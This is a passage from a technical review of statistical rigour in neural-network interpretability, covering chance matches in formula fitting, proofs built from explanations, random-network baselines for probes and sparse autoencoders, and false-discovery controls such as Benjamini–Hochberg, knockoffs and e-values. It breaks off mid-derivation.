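where each $p_m$ comes from a short list, in the simplest case $x$, $x^2$ and sine. The search starts from 40 frequencies and 8 phases for the sine and from 9 shifts for each of the other two, which makes 338 starting points per term. It fits and scores on the same inputs, which favours complicated formulas. The paper also warns that large terms could cancel one another, giving an accurate fit with unstable coefficients.

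The limit on chance correlations gives a rough estimate of how many candidates we can test against a threshold. Suppose that eight numbers determine a learned curve, so that it can vary in seven ways apart from its average height. If the curve were random, the best of $m$ unrelated candidates would explain about $1-m^{-1/3}$ of its variance. We can therefore test about $(1-t)^{-3}$ candidates before we should expect one to reach a threshold $t$ by chance.

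| Share of variance required | Candidates before one passes by luck |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 million |
| 0.999 | 1 billion |

The 338 starting points for a single term are well within the limit at 0.99. But there are about 6.5 million ways to combine three of them, so a three-term formula that explains 99 per cent of the variance would be weak evidence. It would be weaker still because the fit also adjusts $a_m$, $b_m$ and $c_m$ continuously.

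Learned curves tend to be smooth, so systematic near-matches are also likely. Between −1 and 1, the best straight line explains 99.8 per cent of the variance of $\sin x$, so a threshold of 0.99 cannot distinguish the line from the sine. Between −3 and 3, the line explains only 69 per cent. Testing a wider range of inputs shows that the line is the wrong function here, but a learned curve has been trained only on the range that the data covered.

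### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of a network can also help prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight.

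Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. This requires no explanation of how the network works, but the calculation is very long. A shorter proof uses such an explanation to skip cases. For instance, Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. Where the explanation leaves out part of the network, the proof must allow for the worst values that part could take.

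| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | at least 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | at least 95.3% |
| Merge further cases | $2^{21}$ | at least 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | at least 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the proofs treat a number that two parts of the network depend on in different ways. The cruder proof takes the worst value of that number separately for each part. The better proof uses the fact that one part depends mainly on the shared number, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy for about the same amount of calculation.

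A wrong explanation of how a network works can make a proof long or its guarantee weak, but it cannot make the guarantee false. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way, whatever method produced them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of how networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had explained such networks using matrices that represent the rearrangements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used exactly the same set-up and reached a different conclusion, based on families of related rearrangements. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either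 explanation. They combined elements of both into their own explanation and used it to prove that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. They could not prove this for the other 55 per cent. Their explanation may be incomplete, or those networks may work differently.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves a thousand errors of 0.01 each. If they are random, their sum is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless there is a reason they can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

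In 2026 researchers made some progress towards automating such proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one set of latents. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write one by hand for each network. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

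$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could triple a difference, ten layers could magnify an error 59,049 times. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from latents that act together on the same neuron. The researchers reduced this part by training the crosscoder so that one latent dominates at each neuron. Keeping only the dominant latent preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

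### Why features in language models are rarely exact

At least one larger model also contains exact structure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours of the day. This mechanism is built from circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, as one would expect in decimal arithmetic. As with the small networks, the whole numbers come from the task.

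Most things that a language model represents have no such structure. No formula gives the favourability of a film review, so a sentiment feature has no exact value to approach. Even on exact tasks, a network may compute with quantities that vary continuously. MIPS failed for this reason on tasks where the answer was the most frequent number so far. It also failed to find a formula for the difference between two absolute values. The network's hidden state had only two entries in that case, but noise put a few wrong whole numbers into the table that the formula had to fit.

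Superposition also adds noise. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If 50 other features are active at similar strength, they shift the measured value of any one feature by about 15 per cent. The measurement then has less than one reliable decimal digit, even if the feature's true value were a whole number.

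## How often do feature searches find something in a random network?

Without exact values to check against, researchers can test for false discoveries by running the same search on a random network. If the search finds something there, a similar result from a trained network is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

### The dead salmon

The best-known search of a system with nothing to find comes from brain research. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks of tissue from which the scanner records a signal, for a difference between the periods with photographs and those of rest. At a significance threshold of 0.001,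 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

About eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass the 0.001 threshold by chance. Signals in neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, partly because the standard analysis blurs the image, so voxels that pass by chance form clumps that look like an active brain region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained, even at a permitted false discovery rate of 25 per cent, which is unsurprising if chance accounts for half of the original 16.

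Every major software package for brain scans already included such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used them.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a Google language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activation vectors over each sentence's tokens. At every layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and correlated each one with the sentiment of the review. Some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

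Like the salmon's voxels, the correlations can pass a significance test by chance when many are tested. With 300 sentences, any correlation above about 0.11 passes. If a search covered 600 components, about 30 would pass by chance, and the largest chance correlation would be around 0.21. The researchers expect that none of their correlations would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

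The probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network represents the word "awful" by a meaningless vector, but it is the same vector every time, so the average over a sentence still depends on which words the sentence contains. Random layers scramble this information without destroying it. A probe trained on labelled reviews can therefore learn which combinations of numbers go with "awful", though all its information about the word's meaning comes from the labels.

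To measure what training adds, the researchers compared the real network with many random ones. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's accuracy on the trained network, and let $T^{(b)}$ be the accuracy of a new probe on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where # means "the number of". The added ones count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

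This test can also account for the size of the search. A researcher who reports the best of 73,728 latents should compare it with the best latent that the same search finds in each random network, not with a typical latent.

The researchers tried the test on three properties, with 100 random networks each time:

- For sentiment, they used 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers without becoming significant.
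- For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they used 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks.
- For geography, they tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on the places' names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and only their later weights were random.

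In the geography test, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe after the last random layer still explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would also credit those layers with the information already in the embeddings.

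A trained network can contain information about sentiment even when a probe's result is no better than the null. Probes can predict sentiment quite well from the trained BERT, but they can also predict it from the random networks, because the words are in the input. The comparison measures only what training adds to that. It can miss a real addition because, with 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 70 per cent is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points. Training might also gather sentiment into one direction that later layers can use, but a probe that has access to all 768 numbers in BERT's activation vectors might score no higher.

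### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE trains without labels, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the meanings of words from labels. It still finds describable latents in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, every random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained one, and one of these versions kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

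Heap and colleagues took 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 describe them. The fuzzing score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Random networks scored close to trained networks and far above the noise control. For the largest model, the 16 latents from the trained network that they show in detail average 0.85. Five latents from the early layers of the noise control average 0.51.

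In these examples, latents in random networks respond to a particular token in unrelated contexts. One is active on the token "lat", which occurs in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the Russian surname Dovlatov. Another is active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and in the name of the comic-book hero Tony Stark. The model that generated the descriptions incorrectly described this second latent as responding to nouns for people or bodies with authority over something.

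Latents that respond to a single token are usually easy to describe, so they score well. A trained network also has subtler latents, which can score worse. Among the 16 examples, the two from the first layer score 0.96 and 0.97, while the two from layer 28 score 0.71 and 0.63. A high average score may therefore partly reflect how simple the latents are.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. For each latent, they work out what share $p_t$ of its total activity falls on each token $t$ of the vocabulary, using the texts where it is most active. The entropy

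$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the latent responds to one token only, and it grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, whereas in the random ones it stays low. Entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control has high entropy too. But only the trained models have latents that respond to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. For example, one latent in layer 20 responds to parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.64 and an interpretability score of 0.90.

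Why would a random network have describable latents at all? Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that text is sparse to begin with, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words, and random layers preserve this. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\cdot\text{noise},$$

which is a sum of the same sparse features along new directions.

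The other possibility is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random noise through a small random network, an SAE could compress the output almost as well as output that came from sparse input. They don't settle which explanation matters more. The noise control suggests that sparse structure is not enough to produce good descriptions, and that a word must also have the same vector every time it appears.

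Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned features. On Pythia-1B, even a very small SAE that reconstructed the activations poorly got similar interpretability scores. They do not conclude that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest, and they cite earlier studies by Trenton Bricken, Adam Karvonen and their colleagues in which trained and random models did differ.

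### Recovering features that are known to exist

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether an SAE finds the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 directions picked at random from a list of 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best match for a random direction among 3,200 latents would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.39.

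In the more realistic setting, some features were active in one vector out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. In an easier setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but two of the other types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67 per cent of the variance and recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

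These SAE types differ in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 strongest for every input, BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. Such a small difference should not matter so much if SAEs reliably found the true features. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to identify nearly all of these features in the easier setting.

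An SAE can explain most of the variance with few correct directions if those directions match common features. In the realistic setting, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the SAEs recovered almost only common features. When all features are equally common, an SAE can still approximate many vectors well with wrong directions, because there are about $10^{52}$ ways to choose 20 latents out of 3,200.

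The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types.

### Partly random autoencoders

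Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had to keep some of their random starting values. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They tried three restrictions:

- Frozen Decoder: the directions stay random and the encoder learns.
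- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, while the directions and the thresholds for being active learn.

All the SAEs were applied to the same trained network, so these baselines test the SAE and its scores, not whether the language model has learned anything. The next table gives scores, averaged over three training runs, for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

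| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latents that best separate examples of a concept from other examples and trains a classifier on them. Guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the experimenter copies some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan. Other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, should stay the same. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others.

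Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from two different baselines, and no single baseline comes that close on all three measures. The interpretability and editing scores are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, though the body of the paper gives its interpretability score as 0.88. The probing score is from the Frozen Decoder, whose editing score is only 0.55.

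An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the intended one, so a score of 0.55 is close to complete failure. Even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The baselines come within a few points of them on those layers, mainly because none of the SAEs can do the task.

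The interpretability result is also weaker than it looks. The score depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in the Soft-Frozen Decoder the encoder is trained freely. The relevant baseline is the Frozen Encoder, which does much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents score above 0.7, while the average score for the fully trained SAE is 0.90.

### How much can a nearly frozen direction learn?

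The editing score of 0.73 would be the most striking result if the directions behind it were close to random, as Korznikov and colleagues argue they are. They calculate a probability of less than $10^{-315}$ that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder therefore has almost no chance of representing that feature closely.

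But a latent can be useful without representing a feature closely. Let $s$ be a latent's starting direction and $t$ a target direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The rule allows the latent to move to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t,$$

which also has length 1, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its cosine with $s$ is 0.8, and its cosine with $t$ is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to almost any target, so every latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever target training favours. The probability that a random direction would do so is below $10^{-220}$.

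Adding $d$ to the activations therefore pushes them towards $t$ at 60 per cent of full strength. The rest of the push has no particular meaning and may have little effect on later layers. An SAE with this much freedom is not a random baseline.

Tighter limits can test this explanation. The table shows Korznikov and colleagues' results for the same layer and type of SAE, along with the highest cosine a direction can reach with a target perpendicular to its starting position.

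| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with the target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the probing and editing scores fall between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But in the last row, where the directions can't move at all, the editing score drops from 0.68 to 0.56, so editing seems to depend mostly on the small learned part. In probing with one latent, fully frozen directions do as well as directions that can move a little. The probing result therefore holds, but the editing result does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

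### Other replies

There were also some consistent differences that the word "match" leaves out. Korznikov and colleagues made 60 comparisons of single-latent probing and editing across all layers and models. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of them, even with only three training runs per SAE. With so few runs, a non-significant difference is little evidence that two methods are equally good.

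Some people defend SAEs by arguing that a group of latents can represent a concept even if no single latent does. The five-latent test partly supports this. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE is right 90 per cent of the time and the best baseline 83 per cent, so the baseline makes 1.7 times as many errors. Korznikov and colleagues consider such gaps modest. They also point out that people usually label and steer latents one at a time, so success as a group would not justify the most common uses.

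SAEs may also fail because they are allowed too few active latents at once. An SAE with this problem tends to mix correlated features into one direction, and many published SAEs may have it. This does not explain the failures on artificial data, where the target number of active latents was correct and the features were independent.

The tests may be too imprecise to distinguish SAEs that really differ. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which includes the probing and editing tests used here. The audit repeats each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, compares the scores against artificial data with known features, and checks whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks, and the rest were noisier than most researchers assume. A version of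 the probing test was the most reliable, but even it had trouble separating variants of one type of SAE. Similar scores for a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore reflect the test's limits more than a real similarity between the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues largely agree. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

### Luck or a definite reason?

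The salmon's voxels were chance matches, and the correlations with single components of the random BERT most likely were too. Both were barely significant before correction. Correcting for the number of tests removes the voxels and should remove the correlations.

Most of the other false finds are systematic. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, latents from the noise control scored about 0.5 under the same description and scoring procedure, so chance in the scoring can't explain the much higher scores in random networks. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million did not change the pattern. A latent for "Stark" does respond to "Stark" and would pass any significance test with enough text, but this doesn't show that the network learned the feature. The same is true of the probe that reads sentiment from a random BERT.

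Chance only partly explains the good probing scores of random directions, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to some of the 73,728 latents being bound to line up with a concept. For two equally common classes, an accuracy of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. The best of 73,728 unrelated latents would reach that correlation by luck only in a sample of about 155 examples or fewer. In a larger sample, luck still determines which random direction lies closest to the concept, but the selected direction must carry information about it, and the correlation will hold up on new texts.

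*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation errors, such as a missing correction for many tests, from measurements that do not match the claim. It also describes a separate and deeper problem, where several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. More data and stricter thresholds help with estimation errors, but for a latent like "Stark", a researcher needs a null network that receives the same text.

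## Which statistical procedures keep false features out?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 latents are related to sentiment, and that a test with the usual 0.05 threshold has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each of them (its power). The test will detect about 80 of the 100, but about 495 of the 9,900 unrelated latents will also pass, so 86 per cent of the detections will be false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents almost the same calculation for economists who use latents to look for differences between groups in survey answers.

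Several procedures can lower this share. They differ in how many real latents they miss and in what they assume about the data.

### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 latents and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value has to be below $5\times10^{-6}$. The expected number of false finds is then at most 0.05, so the chance of even one is at most 5 per cent. Many searches can use a less strict threshold. Someone who plans to examine every find may not mind if one in ten is false.

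Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure for this situation in 1995. To keep the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ in a search of $m$ latents:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with the limit $k\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and report the first $k$ latents.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and ten latents have p-values of 0.004, 0.024, 0.027, 0.031 and six values of at least 0.2. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The procedure reports the first four latents because the fourth p-value is within its limit, even though the second is above its limit. Bonferroni at the same level reports only the first.

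The limits come from an estimate of the false share. At a cutoff of $p$, at most about $mp$ unrelated latents should pass by chance. If $k$ latents pass in total, the estimated false share is $mp/k$. The procedure picks the longest list that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

The table shows the results of both procedures on the opening example, with the original number of texts and with four times as many. The calculations assume independent latents, equally strong effects and test results that follow a bell curve.

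| Procedure | Real latents found | False finds | Real latents found, four times the texts | False finds, four times the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, threshold 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 100 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 10% | 18 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4 | 0.05 | 85 | 0.05 |

With the smaller sample, either correction removes nearly all the false finds but also most of the real ones. Using four times as much text restores most of the real ones. Without a correction, more text does not reduce the 495 false finds.

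### When latents are correlated

Real latents are not independent. Several may respond to nearly the same words, and others may rarely be active together. Correlation doesn't change the average number of unrelated latents that pass a fixed threshold, but latents that respond to the same words tend to pass or fail together, which makes the number vary more. If the 9,900 unrelated latents were independent, the number passing at 0.05 would typically be within about 22 of the average, 495. If they came in 99 groups of 100 duplicates, it would typically be within about 217.

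Bonferroni is valid however the tests are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, and Carlson doubts that SAE latents meet such conditions. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) explains that, in the worst case, the rate can exceed its target by a factor of about the logarithm of the number of tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure guards against this by dividing $\alpha$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 9.8 for 10,000 latents. In the opening example, it would find about 3 real latents in the smaller sample and 96 in the larger one.

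The choice of procedure matters little when the evidence is strong. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of the structure of neural representations, compares four corrections and gets nearly the same results from each. The p-values of the accepted and rejected candidates were several orders of magnitude apart, and all four cutoffs fell in that gap. The sudden drop in PSLQ leaves a similar gap between a true relation and chance relations.

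Another way to deal with correlations between latents is to measure how large a difference arises by chance when those correlations are preserved. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looks for the latent whose average activity differs most between two sets of texts, and found a largest difference of 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the texts' labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference for any latent each time. Shuffling labels does not affect how the latents vary together, so the comparison allows for both the number of latents and their correlations. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles and never reached 31.55.

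Carlson uses a related method to limit the chance of $k$ or more false finds, where $k$ is a small number the researcher chooses in advance. The method multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for every latent. Repeating this shows how large the $k$-th largest result tends to be when there is nothing to find. Carlson proves that this works even with far more latents than texts, but only for small $k$. To check whether $k$ is small enough, a researcher can assign the texts to two groups at random, so that every find is false, and count the finds.

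A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests included in it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests (three kinds of intervention on each of six models), and 14 remain significant. This limits false positives among the 18 tests, but doesn't account for any earlier search for the components to intervene on. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, apply the same procedure to the latents themselves, separately for each task.

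### Competing with an artificial copy

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which need no p-values, for problems such as finding disease genes. For every latent, a program generates an artificial copy called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another, and with the other latents, as the originals do. More exactly, swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. The program makes the copies without looking at the labels, so a copy contains no information about sentiment that the originals don't.

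The researcher then trains one classifier on all the originals and copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the copy, the score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents score above $t$. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents that score at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest positive $t$ for which

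$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q,$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate, and selects every latent that scores at least that much. Suppose that 40 latents score at least $t$ and three score $-t$ or lower. The estimate is 4/40, which just meets a target of 10 per cent.

In this method, a latent "adds nothing" if it provides no further information about the label once all the other latents are known. An ordinary correlation test checks only whether the latent and the label are related. Requiring further information is stricter and can remove some systematic near-matches. For example, if another latent captures sentiment perfectly, a latent for exclamation marks adds nothing and should score below its copy about half the time. But if the sentiment latent is imperfect, the exclamation-mark latent may still improve the prediction, and the method can correctly select it.

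Knockoffs can be powerful. In data on Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries with them as the original analysis did. But the researcher must know the joint distribution of the candidates, or at least model it well.

### The 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar used knockoffs to look for sentiment latents among only the 512 most active in Pythia-70M, because 4,096 sentences were far too few to estimate the correlations of all 32,768 latents. Filtering by activity doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour latents that match sentiment by chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the knockoff+ rule set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The rule implies that at most 11 latents scored $-0.158$ or lower.

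Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow. If two latents are duplicates, neither adds information once the other is known, so the method can reject both even if they track sentiment perfectly. It can also reject a latent whose relationship to sentiment is real but too weak to meet the threshold.

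The scores suggest that some unselected latents are informative. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. Useless latents should have positive scores about as often as negative ones, so they can account for only about 180 of the 332. That leaves about 150 informative latents, give or take 20. The 129 selected latents probably include a dozen false ones, so perhaps 35 of the latents that Enkhbayar calls noise are informative.

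Half of the useless latents should have negative scores, and the threshold depends on counting them. The method therefore gives no reason to describe latents with strongly negative scores as "actively misleading", as Enkhbayar does.

A more serious problem is that Enkhbayar generates the copies from a Gaussian model, a bell curve in many dimensions. Latents are never negative and are usually zero. The latent with the third-highest score is active in only 5 per cent of the sentences. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would be negative at least 40 per cent of the time and almost never exactly zero. This latent would be easy to tell from such a copy, so the two are not interchangeable and the 10 per cent guarantee no longer applies. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian model but also says that the method does not assume normality.

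The actual false discovery rate may still be close to 10 per cent, since Candès and colleagues found in early experiments that knockoffs tolerate some error in the distribution. A researcher could check this by shuffling the sentiment labels and running the procedure again, because every selected latent would then be false. Enkhbayar doesn't report doing this. Enkhbayar also estimates the 131,328 variances and covariances among 512 latents from 4,096 sentences. Estimating them doesn't require labels, so a researcher could easily improve the estimates by using millions of sentences.

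The average score of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of the other scores. Enkhbayar interprets this as a clear separation between signal and noise, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because selecting the highest scores always creates some separation. Even if the scores were random numbers from a bell curve, the top quarter would average about twice the size of the rest.

Enkhbayar measured the other figure, the classifier's accuracy of 77.4 per cent, on the sentences used to train it. According to the main text, the classifier had 1,024 inputs, the 512 latents and their copies. With that many inputs and 4,096 sentences, simple least-squares fitting would get about 72 per cent of the training labels right even if every input were random. Enkhbayar's classifier penalizes large weights, which would lower the 72 per cent somewhat. Accuracy on new sentences would be much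 better evidence.

Even a perfect application of knockoffs would show only that the latents are associated with the label, as Enkhbayar says, not that Pythia uses them.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Researchers often check their results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which makes ordinary p-values invalid. Someone who tests at the 0.05 level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 19 per cent chance of a false positive.

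An e-value is a measure of evidence that allows such checks. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

Suppose we ablate a latent on one prompt after another. The null hypothesis is that the ablation is as likely to improve the model's answer as to make it worse. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets 40 per cent of the current fortune on "worse" each time, so a win multiplies the fortune by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the null hypothesis is true, the average fortune stays at one dollar. If the ablation makes the answer worse 70 per cent of the time, the fortune typically reaches 20 dollars after about 36 prompts.

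The sequence of fortunes is an e-process, which means the fortune is a valid e-value whenever the gambler stops. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 dollars would leave with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. We can therefore check the result after every prompt without increasing the risk of a false discovery.

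Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, turned this into a procedure for many hypotheses called e-BH. It ranks $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$\frac{k\,e_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac1\alpha,$$

where $e_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest, and reports the first $k$ hypotheses. A single find among 89 candidates needs an e-value of at least 1,780 when $\alpha$ is 0.05. If there are six finds, each needs only 297.

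This procedure controls the false discovery rate whatever the correlations between the latents. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) goes through the short proof. If there are $R$ finds, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that e-value. Adding up over the false finds gives

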